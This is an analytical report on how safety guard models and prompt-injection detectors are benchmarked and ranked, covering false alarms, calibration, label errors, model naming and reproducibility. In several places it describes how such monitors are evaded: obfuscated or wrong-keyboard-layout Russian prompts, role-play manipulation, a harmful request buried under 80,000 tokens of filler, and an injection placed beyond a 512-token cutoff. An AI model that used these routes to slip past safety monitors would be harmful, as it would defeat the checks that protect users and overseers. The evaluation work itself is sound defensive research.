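| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 35.8% | 0.623 | 10 |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 53.7% | 0.525 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner | 51.1% | 22.5% | 0.643 | 9 |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 11.9% | 0.668 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11.0% | 0.612 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24.9% | 7.2% | 0.588 | 12 |
| MetaHateBERT | 15.8% | 10.1% | 0.529 | 13 |

The top-ranked model flags almost half of the safe examples. A detector that flagged everything would have a higher detection rate, so detection rate alone cannot justify the ranking. Such a detector would also have a higher F1 (0.71) than eight of the 14 models.

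In some pairs in the table, one model is clearly better because it catches more unsafe content and raises fewer false alarms. Nemotron Safety Guard beats WildGuard, MD-Judge, EthicalEye and PoliteGuard on both measures, while Qwen3Guard beats only PoliteGuard on both. Qwen3Guard catches 6.7 percentage points more of the unsafe examples than Nemotron Safety Guard but also flags 14.8 points more of the safe ones, so choosing between them requires a judgement about how much each kind of error matters.

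Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on the researchers' decision to count its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* reports that counting it as safe would have lowered the model's detection rate to 46.75% and its rank to tenth. Its false positive rate would then be about 7%, lower than that of ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard, and it would still catch more than any of the three. Two of those models are much larger than Qwen3Guard, so part of the surprising result holds up on this test set.

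The wider conclusion that larger models are not safer has less support. The researchers describe an "inverse correlation" between size and detection, but the correlation they calculated is slightly positive (0.21). With only 14 models, chance would often produce a correlation of that size (p = 0.48).

The ranking also depends on how many examples each dataset supplies. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text with automatic toxicity scores, supplies 73% of the unsafe examples. StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, supplies only 154. Qwen3Guard caught 54.5% of those, while the next four models in the ranking caught all of them. If the four datasets had equal weight, Qwen3Guard would fall to sixth place and Nemotron Safety Guard would lead.

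RealToxicityPrompts is also the only source of safe examples, and these are unusually difficult because most are borderline. The researchers labelled a text unsafe if its highest toxicity score was above 0.5, and about 79% of the "safe" texts score between 0.3 and 0.5. The false positive rates in the table are therefore probably much higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. Qwen3Guard's rate may be below 46% in a real product, but this test set can't show how far below, or whether Nemotron Safety Guard's rate would improve by as much.

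The researchers also left out outputs that produced an error and could not be read. GuardReasoner's detection rate of 98.98% on HarmBench, another of the four sources, is consistent with 97 prompts out of 98, but the set has 103. If the five missing prompts counted as misses, the rate would be 94.2%. The operator of a live service cannot leave a message out, and has to decide whether to let it through or block it when the verdict is unreadable.

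### Opposite errors and misplaced confidence

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) presents a leaderboard that reports the two kinds of error separately. Hu took about 200 examples from each of seven public datasets, roughly half of them harmful, and gave every model the same 1,400 or so examples. The leaderboard compares six general-purpose language models and four guard models, with three more models for reference. Hu asked each general-purpose model whether to flag the text and how confident it was, on a scale from 1 to 10. Where possible, Hu also recorded the probability that the model assigned to its choice.

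| General-purpose model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (reference) | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini differ by only two points in accuracy but make nearly opposite mistakes. To compare such models, Hu uses an expected cost, which is the false positive rate times the share of benign content, plus the miss rate times the share of harmful content, with the second term multiplied by how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose 5% of content is harmful. If the two errors are equally bad, the expected cost per message is 0.12 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B, so OLMo-2-7B does better despite its lower accuracy. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the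 figures are 0.23 and 0.20, and Qwen2.5-32B does better.

Hu's comparison omits the baseline of letting everything through. In the first case, that baseline has a cost of only 0.05, lower than either model's. Applying the same formula to other base rates and multipliers shows that whenever OLMo-2-7B has a lower cost than Qwen2.5-32B, using no detector has a lower cost still. A model can therefore look like the best choice for rare harms merely because it flags so little.

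The four guard models had lower false positive rates than the general-purpose models, whose average of 32.9% is high partly because of Llama-3.1-8B. These figures exclude the dataset on everyday morality, which is outside the guard models' task. Llama Guard 3 had a false positive rate of 4.8% but missed 34.5% of harmful examples, and ShieldGemma had a rate of 3.8% but missed 50.2%. WildGuard was more balanced, with a false positive rate of 13.1% and 10.9% of harmful examples missed, but its training data overlap with one of the seven datasets, as do those of Aegis, the fourth guard model.

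A detector is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Hu found all six general-purpose models overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of decisions with similar confidence. It ranged from 0.126 for Qwen2.5-32B, the best, to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. A detector can score well on this measure and still detect poorly. OLMo-2-7B had an error of 0.127 but missed over half of the harmful content.

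Temperature scaling is an easy way to reduce this kind of overconfidence. The tester divides the logarithm of the odds between the two answers (the log-odds) by a constant, which is unrelated to the temperature setting that controls randomness in a model's output. For Llama-3.1-8B the best constant was 9. Log-odds of 4.5 correspond to a probability of 98.9%, and dividing them by 9 gives 0.5, or 62%. The answer with the higher probability stays the same, so accuracy and rank don't change. Across the six models, the correction cut the calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. It would affect a team that flags only messages with a probability above 90%, because a message that fell from 98.9% to 62% would no longer be flagged.

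A table's order can also change when people review the cases a model is least confident about. Hu calculated each model's error rate on the half of its decisions about which it was most confident, as if reviewers handled the rest. Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 20.5% to the same 8.4%. OLMo-2-7B's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because it was confident in many of its mistakes. Temperature scaling does not help here, because it does not change how a model's decisions rank by confidence.

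The balance between false alarms and misses depends partly on the test's wording. In the main test, answer (A) meant "flag" and (B) meant "do not flag". Hu swapped the letters for four models on three datasets, and in four of the 12 combinations the model switched from mostly false alarms to mostly misses, or the reverse. On the morality dataset, OLMo-2-7B flagged 3% of benign examples before the swap and 73% after it. Hu therefore compares models only under one fixed prompt. This is fair to all of them, but another equally fair prompt could have produced a different order.

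### Whose definition of unsafe?

Detectors and datasets follow different policies. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard model, describes their categories as often incompatible and compares detectors only on broad yes-or-no questions. This makes it possible to calculate scores, but a detector is still marked down for missing harms that its developers never meant it to catch. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm, and in Hu's test it missed most of the harmful examples in BeaverTails, which has 14 types. *PolyGuard*, a comparison of 19 guard models on data derived from written safety policies, finds that newer models cover more kinds of risk but may do worse on the common ones. An older model could therefore rank above its successor on a suite limited to common harms but below it on a broader suite.

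Testers also supply different policies to detectors that accept one from the user. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on another new guard model, tests the rival gpt-oss-safeguard with the annotation standards used for YuFeng-XGuard's own training data. Artificial Analysis wrote a broad policy for gpt-oss-safeguard that allows mentions of sensitive topics in news, fiction or education. The Domyn researchers wrote a separate policy for each category of harm. The three comparisons therefore rank gpt-oss-safeguard on three different tasks.

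The cutoff between safe and unsafe can change which detector ranks first, even when the dataset and detector outputs stay the same. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* repeats its analysis with five cutoffs for the toxicity scores in RealToxicityPrompts. The last column below is calculated from the share of unsafe examples.

| Cutoff | Share of examples labelled unsafe | Highest F1 among the 14 models | Qwen3Guard's place by F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
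|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | Qwen3Guard, 0.82 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 79.3% | Qwen3Guard, 0.82 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | Nemotron Safety Guard, 0.76 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 32.0% | DynaGuard, 0.62 | 7 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | Granite Guardian, 0.55 | 10 | 0.39 |

The researchers call the ranking stable across cutoffs. The top places barely change when models are ranked by detection rate, but four different models lead at different cutoffs when they are ranked by F1. The researchers also justify the cutoff of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own results each of the top five models has a higher F1 at 0.4. Even if F1 did peak at 0.5, that would be a poor reason to choose it, because harm would then be defined by how well the detectors match the definition. At the two lowest cutoffs, flagging everything gives a higher F1 than any of the 14 models, which suggests that much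 of the movement in F1 comes from the changing base rate.

### When the label is wrong

Labels can be wrong even when the policy is clear, and these errors don't lower all scores equally. Suppose 10 of 200 labels are wrong. A perfect detector agrees with the other 190 and scores 95%. A second detector, trained on data from the same annotators, repeats eight of their ten mistakes and makes five of its own. It agrees with 193 labels and scores 96.5%, so it ranks above the perfect detector despite being wrong on 13 examples.

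Direct evidence on label errors in these datasets is thin. Hu had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 25 examples from each of six datasets without seeing the existing labels. Hu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Overall, the two models scored 0.89 and 0.87 against the existing labels. On the Aegis dataset they scored only 0.68 and 0.61, which corresponds to roughly four or five disputed labels out of 25, although they agreed with each other at 0.91. This pattern suggests that the disagreement came from the Aegis labels, or their conversion to two classes, rather than from careless relabeling. However, the two models may share a bias, and 25 examples are too few to estimate an error rate. If even a tenth of the Aegis labels were wrong, a gap of one or two points between detectors on that dataset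 would be weak evidence that one is better.

Human checks can give more favourable results. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a doctoral student and an undergraduate reviewed 128 examples from GuardSet, a dataset for guard models. One agreed with all 128 labels and the other with 127. They judged whether each label was correct and fitted its explanation, so they apparently saw the label first. Accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at the same one independently, so Hu's blind method is the stricter test.

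Many of the labels in the Domyn study come from software. The toxicity scores in RealToxicityPrompts were produced by Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, and the researchers averaged each prompt's score with the score for the text that follows it. A mild prompt scoring 0.2 with a toxic continuation scoring 0.9 averages 0.55, so the example counts as unsafe. The researchers also state that they evaluated only prompts. If the detectors did not see the continuation, some of the recorded misses are correct judgements of the text they were given. Detectors that flag a lot would benefit from such labels, since they would sometimes get credit for flagging harmless prompts.

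### Language and speed

Both Safety-Flag and the Domyn study use only English, so their rankings don't show which classifier would work best for a service with mostly German or Turkish users. A detector with an F1 of 0.90 in English and 0.60 in German would rank above one with 0.85 and 0.80 in an English-only table, but it would be the worse choice for a bilingual service. A claim of multilingual coverage is also worth checking against the list of datasets. Goehausen and Sousa say their evaluation covers two multilingual benchmarks, with nine and eight languages, but neither is among the 16 datasets behind their main results.

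A single speed figure can leave out as much as a single F1 score. Gate AI takes 104 milliseconds on average, the lowest mean among the detectors for which Goehausen and Sousa found figures; Lakera Guard, the next fastest, averages 140. But Gate AI works in two stages. About 90% of requests need only the first, and the rest go on to a second analysis. Half of all requests finish within 53 milliseconds, while the slowest 5% take at least 571. A voice assistant that has to answer within a third of a second might do better with a detector that is slower on average but has no such delays. Artificial Analysis tests speed one request at a time, which makes detectors comparable but doesn't show how they slow down when thousands of users write at once.

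## Can a reader tell which model was tested, and repeat the test?

Wizwand's table for the WildGuard test set lists "Llama-Guard-3-8B" with an F1 of 76.85 and "LlamaGuard3-8B" with an F1 of 70.7. Both names refer to the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, and neither row explains the gap. To explain it, a reader has to know which model each tester ran and how each test turned the model's output into a score. Many tables give too little detail on both points.

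### One name, several detectors

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models and moderation services and listed each version separately. F1 scores often differ widely between versions of the same product.

| Shortened name | Version | F1 on code generation | F1 on cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 1 | 0.3 | 19.8 |
| MD-Judge | 2 | 56.5 | 89.1 |
| OpenAI moderation | TextMod | 0.0 | 0.8 |
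| OpenAI moderation | OmniMod | 0.3 | 59.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Aegis | Permissive | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Aegis | Defensive | 63.5 | 85.6 |

On cybersecurity, MD-Judge 2 has the highest F1 of all 19 entries and MD-Judge 1 has the third lowest, so a reader would learn very little from a row labelled only "MD-Judge". The larger Llama Guard 3 beats the smaller one by 30 points on cybersecurity but trails it by 36 on code generation. A reader who assumed that an unspecified "Llama Guard 3" was the larger model could overestimate or underestimate that model's score by 30 points or more.

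The security company Protect AI has published two versions of a prompt-injection detector, and their names differ only by a "v2" at the end. A table that drops this ending, or the owner's name, makes the detector hard to identify. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a small guard model from HiveTrace and compares it with 34 others. The list includes "deberta-v3-base-injection", "deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2" and "deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-detection", all without the owner's name. The "v2" entry is Protect AI's, but a reader can't tell that from the list, or whether one of the others is the company's first version. Another entry, "promptguard", could be Meta's first Prompt Guard or an unrelated detector.

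Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes use the same files, so even a complete file name does not show which mode was tested. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the largest version an average F1 of 90.0 over seven sets of English prompts, ahead of 87.0 for its nearest rival, the guard model PolyGuard. But this average uses whichever mode did better on each set. The published scores average 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, so Qwen3Guard would rank behind PolyGuard if either mode were used throughout. The Qwen Team explains the choice beneath its table and underlines the scores it used, but anyone who copies only the 90.0 leaves out that explanation.

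Later comparisons do not always identify the mode or variant tested. *YuFeng-XGuard* lists the modes in separate rows, and in its multilingual test the largest Qwen3Guard model averages 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode. Wizwand has entries such as "Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen-strict", but its *Binary Safety Classification on wildguard prompt safety* lists "Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B" without a mode. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a guard model that checks responses sentence by sentence, tests both the standard Qwen3Guard ("Gen") and the token-by-token variant ("Stream"). Its table of scores for complete responses lists only "Qwen3Guard-8B", which could be either.

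Readers can sometimes work out which mode was tested by checking other published results. Oblakov and colleagues report an F1 of 66.1 for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI Moderation, a public set of prompts. The Qwen Team reports 66.5 for that model in strict mode and 77.6 in loose mode, so Oblakov and colleagues almost certainly used strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe.

With a hosted service, the tester never receives the model file. The provider can replace the model or change its threshold or instructions without renaming the product, so a message that passed in March may be flagged in April. Kang and colleagues list Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail in their results table by product name alone. They also list "LLM Guard", which had the highest F1 on all three kinds of social media content. In their test it ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and it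 could score quite differently with another model.

### One detector, several names

The name of the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 is spelled in at least four ways. Wizwand's WildGuard table uses two of them, Wizwand's *Safety Classification on DynaBench (test)* uses "LlamaGuard-3-8B", and *YuFeng-XGuard* uses "Llama3Guard-8B". Software that matches names character by character would treat these as four detectors, and the WildGuard table does rank the model twice, in separate rows. A reader who searches for one spelling can also miss important results. For example, the model's F1 of only 13.1 on DynaBench is listed under "LlamaGuard-3-8B". DynaBench, the test set from *DynaGuard* (2025), requires detectors to apply rules written for a particular business.

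Developers also rename their detectors. According to Mozilla.ai's page *PIGuard*, the prompt-injection detector InjecGuard became PIGuard for licensing reasons, and the old repository stayed online so that existing software would keep working. The two repositories share an architecture and the label "injection", but Mozilla.ai calls PIGuard the "maintained successor", which suggests that its files could change while InjecGuard's stay the same. A score published for InjecGuard therefore applies to PIGuard only if the files match.

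Other companies republish detectors under their own names. HikmaAI offers a compressed copy of Protect AI's second version as "hikmaai-deberta-injection". It halved the file size by storing each of the model's numbers in eight bits instead of 32, and did not retrain the model. This rounding can change some verdicts, but HikmaAI publishes no accuracy figures for the copy, so Protect AI's scores are only an estimate of how well the copy works.

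HikmaAI recommends a threshold of 0.85, but its page also shows how to load the detector with a standard tool that normally returns the more probable label, which for two labels means a threshold of 0.5. A message with an injection score of 0.7 would be flagged at 0.5 but not at 0.85. The repository contains both the compressed and the uncompressed model, so a reader cannot tell from its name which one was tested. The page's automatic record of the model's origin lists Microsoft's DeBERTa as the base model and omits Protect AI, which HikmaAI credits in its own description.

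### Test sets with shared names

Kang and colleagues' benchmark is called GuardSet-X in one version of their paper and Poly-Guard in another. The version titled *GUARDSET-X* links to data and code repositories called PolyGuard. PolyGuard is also the name of the guard model that came second to Qwen3Guard, and of a group of Russian and English test sets in the HiveTraceGuard-Pro comparison. "We tested on PolyGuard" could therefore refer to either of two unrelated benchmarks. GuardSet, without the X, is a separate dataset.

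A test set can keep its name while its contents change. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports results on "WildGuardMix Test", which comes from the developers of WildGuard. The original data has one label for whether a prompt is harmful and another for whether it is adversarial, meaning worded to get around a model's defences. *Trust The Typical* counts a prompt as harmful if either label applies, and takes its safe examples from three other datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. A harmless question phrased like a jailbreak is therefore safe under the original harm label but harmful in this version. Because the safe and harmful examples come from different datasets, a detector could also do well by recognising differences in writing style. The results are not comparable with ordinary WildGuard scores.

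### What does identify a detector

Several details together are enough to identify what a tester ran.

| Detail | What it settles | Case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Repository, with owner | who published the model, and where | three similar DeBERTa names without owners |
| Commit hash | the exact state of every file in the repository | a template or program file edited after the test |
| File hash | whether two model files are identical | InjecGuard and PIGuard |
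| Precision | how many bits store each number | HikmaAI's compressed and uncompressed models |
| Mode and threshold | how an output becomes a label | Qwen3Guard, strict or loose |
| Prompt template | the text placed around each message | any guard model that reads a written policy |
| Date and version string | which model a hosted service was using | Azure Content Safety, Bedrock Guardrail |

A commit hash is a string of letters and digits that identifies one saved state of a repository. If the owner changes any file, the new state gets a new hash, and users can still request the old state. A file hash is a similar string calculated from the contents of a single file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, but renaming the file or copying it to another owner's repository does not.

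Testers need both the commit hash and a hash of the model file. PIGuard comes with its own program code, which runs when a user loads the model, and only the commit hash covers that code. In HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the safety policy is part of the chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the format the model requires. Someone could delete the policy's line on weapons and change the detector's verdicts without touching the model file. Testers need the file hash to confirm that a copy of the model file in another repository is identical to the original, which a commit hash can't show.

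Taking the prompt template from the repository is safer than taking it from a publication. For example, the paper on HiveTraceGuard-Pro prints a placeholder instead of one of the policy's categories and refers readers to the repository for the full text. A tester who copied the prompt from the paper would be running a slightly different detector.

Outsiders cannot hash a hosted model's files because they do not have them. Some providers let users request a dated version of a model, and a tester can record the version's name. If a provider offers only a product name, the tester can record the date of the test so that readers know the service may have changed since. Nobody outside the company can then be certain of repeating the original test, even if the tester kept perfect records.

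### From the model file to a score

The same detector can get different scores on the same examples in two runs. Oblakov and colleagues tested HiveTraceGuard-Pro with two harnesses, programs that feed test examples to a detector and calculate the results. They used one to compare it with other detectors and the other for internal tests. The table below covers Russian prompts that the researchers had altered, for example by inserting symbols or writing them in Latin letters.

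| Test examples | Measure | Comparison harness | Internal harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered requests | False alarms among 3,599 safe | 475 | 500 |
| Altered requests | Misses among 2,756 harmful | 354 | 339 |
| Altered requests | F1 | 0.853 | 0.852 |
| Responses | False alarms among 884 safe | 23 | 38 |
| Responses | Misses among 61 harmful | 10 | 11 |
| Responses | F1 | 0.756 | 0.671 |

On the requests, the two F1 scores are nearly equal even though at least 40 verdicts differ, because extra false alarms in one harness roughly balance extra misses in the other. On the responses, a net increase of 16 errors in 945 examples lowers F1 by 8.5 points. The drop is this large because only 61 of the responses are harmful, and 15 more false alarms are many compared with about 50 correct flags. Oblakov and colleagues attribute such differences to the way each harness runs the model, but they don't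 isolate the step responsible, and differences can arise at every stage between the model file and the table.

**Loading the model.** Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, and two common 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, round them differently. Suppose a guard model scores "unsafe" at 10.02 and "safe" at 10.01. The two scores stay different in fp16, but bf16 is coarser and rounds both to 10. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's sample code returns "unsafe" only if that answer has the higher score, so it would label this message unsafe in fp16 and safe in bf16. Software libraries and graphics chips may also add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Such changes are usually small and affect only borderline messages. Two runs of HiveTraceGuard-Pro on the same set of attacks detected 80.2% and 80.6% of them, a difference that Oblakov and colleagues attribute to the serving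 configuration.

Speed depends far more on the setup. The same model had a median response time of 14.3 milliseconds in the main comparison and 32.75 milliseconds in a separate run with other settings. It was the fastest of the 15 detectors in the main comparison by only 0.41 milliseconds, so a speed ranking is meaningful only within one setup.

A guard model can be given a response either as the assistant's reply to a user's request or as a text on its own. Oblakov and colleagues used the second form for all their main response scores. They left out the original request and presented each response as if a user had written it, after an empty first message. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's documentation recommends the first form for real use. Switching to that form lowered the average F1 over the safe and unsafe classes from 0.807 to 0.799 on the English test set Aegis 2.0. The change is small, but they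 tried it on only one dataset. They also warn that omitting the empty message would mean testing a different configuration, and few people rebuilding the test would guess that the message is needed.

A template can also discard part of the input without warning. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's template drops any system message, which is where a tester would normally put instructions. A tester who put a custom policy there would get scores for the built-in policy instead, and those scores would look ordinary.

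A detector's result on a long text can depend on how the tester cuts it. HikmaAI's sample code keeps the first 512 tokens and drops the rest. If a web page of 2,000 tokens has an injection in its last paragraph, the detector never receives it and will probably label the page safe. A tester who split the page into four parts and checked each one could catch the injection with the same model. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's full prompt begins with the policy and ends with the message to judge, so cutting either end removes text the model needs. The model's own code cuts nothing, but in one trial the model labelled a harmful request safe after the researchers had buried it under about 80,000 tokens of filler.

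**Reading the verdict.** Like the Domyn researchers, Oblakov and colleagues left out unreadable outputs and scored each detector only on the remaining examples. Of the 1,540 combinations of 35 detectors and 44 datasets, 81 have scores that cover only part of the dataset. In the worst case, 421 of 1,709 examples are missing. A detector that was right on 90% of the remaining 1,288 would score only 68% on the full set if missing verdicts counted as errors.

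WildGuard has no result for Russian responses in the PolyGuard test, so Oblakov and colleagues averaged its other three PolyGuard results and got 0.83. If they had entered a zero instead, the harmonic mean for the group would have been zero, and WildGuard's overall score, a geometric mean, would have fallen from 0.62 to zero. A zero would have been too harsh for a missing result, but the rule for handling missing results can change a score greatly, and it rarely appears beside a ranking.

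**Choosing the examples.** The two harnesses used different numbers of Aegis 2.0 responses, 813 and 852, with all of the difference among the safe examples. For ToxicChat, Oblakov and colleagues searched a release with 10,166 examples for overlap with their training data, but calculated scores on a part with 5,083. If testers report only the dataset's name, readers can't tell which release or part they used. Even Mozilla.ai's page on PIGuard, which records the harness version for every score, lists each dataset revision as "unspecified". Random samples create the same problem on a smaller scale. If two testers each draw 200 examples from a large dataset, they run different tests unless one reuses the other's draw. That requires a published list of the examples or the random seed, the starting number from which software can recreate the draw.

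Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one calculated with "unsafe" as the class to find and the other with "safe". In the internal harness, HiveTraceGuard-Pro correctly passed 846 safe responses, wrongly flagged 38 and missed 11 harmful ones. Its F1 for the safe class is 2 × 846 / (2 × 846 + 38 + 11), or 0.972. Its F1 for the unsafe class is 0.671, so its macro F1 is 0.821. A table headed only "F1" could correctly report either 0.671 or 0.821 for the same verdicts.

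Identical results sometimes look different because papers report different metrics. On SimpleSafetyTests, Oblakov and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.0 for both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, while the Qwen Team reports an F1 of 99.5 for both. The set has no safe prompts, so precision is 1, and a detection rate of 0.99 gives an F1 of 2 × 0.99 / 1.99, or 0.995.

### Why Llama Guard 3 has two scores on one test

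Wizwand's WildGuard table has two scores for Llama Guard 3, one for judging prompts and the other for judging responses. The WildGuard test set has labels for both tasks.

Wizwand dates the row with 70.7 to June 2026. That score and the others Wizwand lists for June 2026 all appear in the *SentGuard* table of scores for complete responses. Wizwand dates the row with 76.85 to September 2025, along with rows for several activation probes and for TPC, or truncated polynomial classifier. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method for recognising harmful prompts, so the 76.85 is very probably a score for classifying prompts.

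The Qwen Team's results support this explanation. The team reports an F1 for Llama Guard 3 of 76.4 on WildGuard's prompts and 69.5 on its responses, a gap of 6.9 points, compared with 6.15 in Wizwand's table. The difference in task accounts for nearly all of the discrepancy. The remaining differences, 0.45 points on prompts and 1.2 on responses, are small enough to come from ordinary variation between runs.

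Judging by their dates, ten of the 17 rows in Wizwand's table are prompt scores and seven are response scores, so the table ranks results from two tasks together. WildGuard is twelfth with its response score, 75.3. Its prompt score, which the Qwen Team reports as 88.9, would put it just above the current leader, TPC, at 88.5. Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe can still be compared with the higher of the two Llama Guard 3 rows, because both are prompt scores. Wizwand does name the task in the title of another table, *Full-response Safety Guardrail Classification on XSTest (test)*, which includes *SentGuard*'s results on that test set.

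WildGuard has yet another score, 90.37, in Wizwand's table for WildGuard prompts. That table uses macro F1, whereas the Qwen Team's 88.9 is an ordinary F1. The different metric could explain the whole gap of about 1.5 points, although the row also lists the vLLM library, which may have had a small effect.

Other discrepancies are harder to explain. The next table compares F1 scores from three papers for the same two guard models.

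| Test set | Detector | Qwen Team | Yu and colleagues | Oblakov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, responses | Llama Guard 3 8B | 67.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| BeaverTails, responses | WildGuard | 84.4 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Safe-RLHF, responses | Llama Guard 3 8B | 45.2 | 88.7 | – |
| Safe-RLHF, responses | WildGuard | 64.2 | 92.3 | – |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.5 | – | 79.0 |
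| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | WildGuard | 72.1 | – | 72.7 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | – | 29.9 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | WildGuard | 70.8 | – | 43.5 |

On BeaverTails and OpenAI Moderation, independent runs agree to within a point, so it is unlikely that either team used the wrong model file or a badly written prompt, which would probably have affected every test set. The large gaps appear only on Safe-RLHF and ToxicChat, and on each of these both detectors' scores shift in the same direction. The more likely cause is therefore a difference in the test data, such as the selection of examples, the labels or the share of unsafe content, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. On Safe-RLHF, one model's scores differ by 43.5 points between the two papers, which is more than most of the gaps between competing detectors, so a ranking that mixed the papers' figures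 could not be trusted.

### Rerunning, reimplementing and testing on new data

People use "reproduce" for three kinds of check, and each supports a different conclusion. A tester can rerun the same code on the same examples, rebuild the test from its description, or test the same detector on newly collected examples.

A rerun checks whether the published figure follows from the published materials. When Oblakov and colleagues scored three of their test sets again, they reproduced all 18 summary figures to ten decimal places. They also publish a short program that downloads HiveTraceGuard-Pro and reproduces the paper's macro F1 of 0.813 on Aegis 2.0. Outsiders can run this check themselves, which most detector papers don't make possible. However, a rerun repeats any mistake in the code or data. For example, Raucle's job, which runs every Monday, would repeat any error caused by a mislabelled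 prompt or a faulty adapter.

Reimplementing a test can expose such mistakes, and it shows whether a score depends on unreported choices. For example, the two HiveTrace harnesses, both from one team, produced matching results on requests, which makes the F1 of 0.85 more credible. On responses they produced 0.756 and 0.671, so both of those scores should be treated with caution.

A description that sounds precise may not be enough to rebuild a test. One of HiveTrace's tests imitates Russian text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The test code leaves five Cyrillic letters unchanged, but an early version of the training code turned them into punctuation marks. The detector trained with that version missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in this form. The researchers then matched the two conversions and adjusted the mix of training examples, and the released detector missed 12.5%. Because they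 made both changes, matching the conversions may not explain the whole improvement. Two programmers who each wrote a "wrong keyboard layout" test could easily differ in the same way.

HiveTrace has not released its evaluation code or internal test sets. Sixteen of the 19 groups of tests in its comparison use public data. Another team could reimplement those, but would have to write its own adapters for 35 detectors. The other three groups use HiveTrace's internal data, so outsiders can't repeat them. Leaving out those three moves HiveTraceGuard-Pro from third place to fifth. When the paper appeared, no third party had reproduced its main comparison.

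A product team most needs to know whether the detector will behave similarly on new messages, which a test on new data can show. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian conversations before development began and used them only once, after the detector was final. The detector flagged 142 of the 156 requests. All 156 were attacks or harmful requests, so the test could not measure false alarms on requests. It wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 safe responses, a false positive rate of 56.3%, compared with 4.3% on the Russian responses used during development.

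The 4.3% may have been correct. The responses in the reserved set all come from conversations in which a user tried to manipulate the assistant, often through role-play, and many of the safe ones continue the story in character without giving harmful information. The operator of a role-play app would do better to plan for the higher rate. The operator of a customer-service assistant would need a test on its own replies, because neither set closely resembles them.

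## How precise is one score from 128 examples per class?

The invented detector that caught 115 of 128 unsafe prompts had a detection rate of 89.8%. If the tester collected another 128 prompts in the same way, the rate would probably differ slightly, even with the same detector and settings. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. A tester can estimate its size from a single test, and *evalci* (2026) introduces software for doing so. The paper notes that most published evaluations of language models omit this estimate.

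### From a score to an interval

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. On this view, a detector has a true detection rate over the whole population, and its score on 128 prompts estimates that rate. A detector with a true rate of 90% would catch about 115 of 128 prompts on average. In about 96% of tests, it would catch between 108 and 121 and score between 84% and 95%.

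A tester has to estimate the true rate from the score, and usually starts with the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the two. For a share p of n examples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.027 for 115 of 128. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from 84.6% to 95.1%. The "95%" means that if testers repeated the procedure many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate.

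Miller recommends this simple interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* against using it on tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true rates and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The method works worst for rates near 0% and 100%. For one false alarm among 128 safe prompts, it gives an interval from −0.7% to 2.3%. For no false alarms, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known to be exactly zero.

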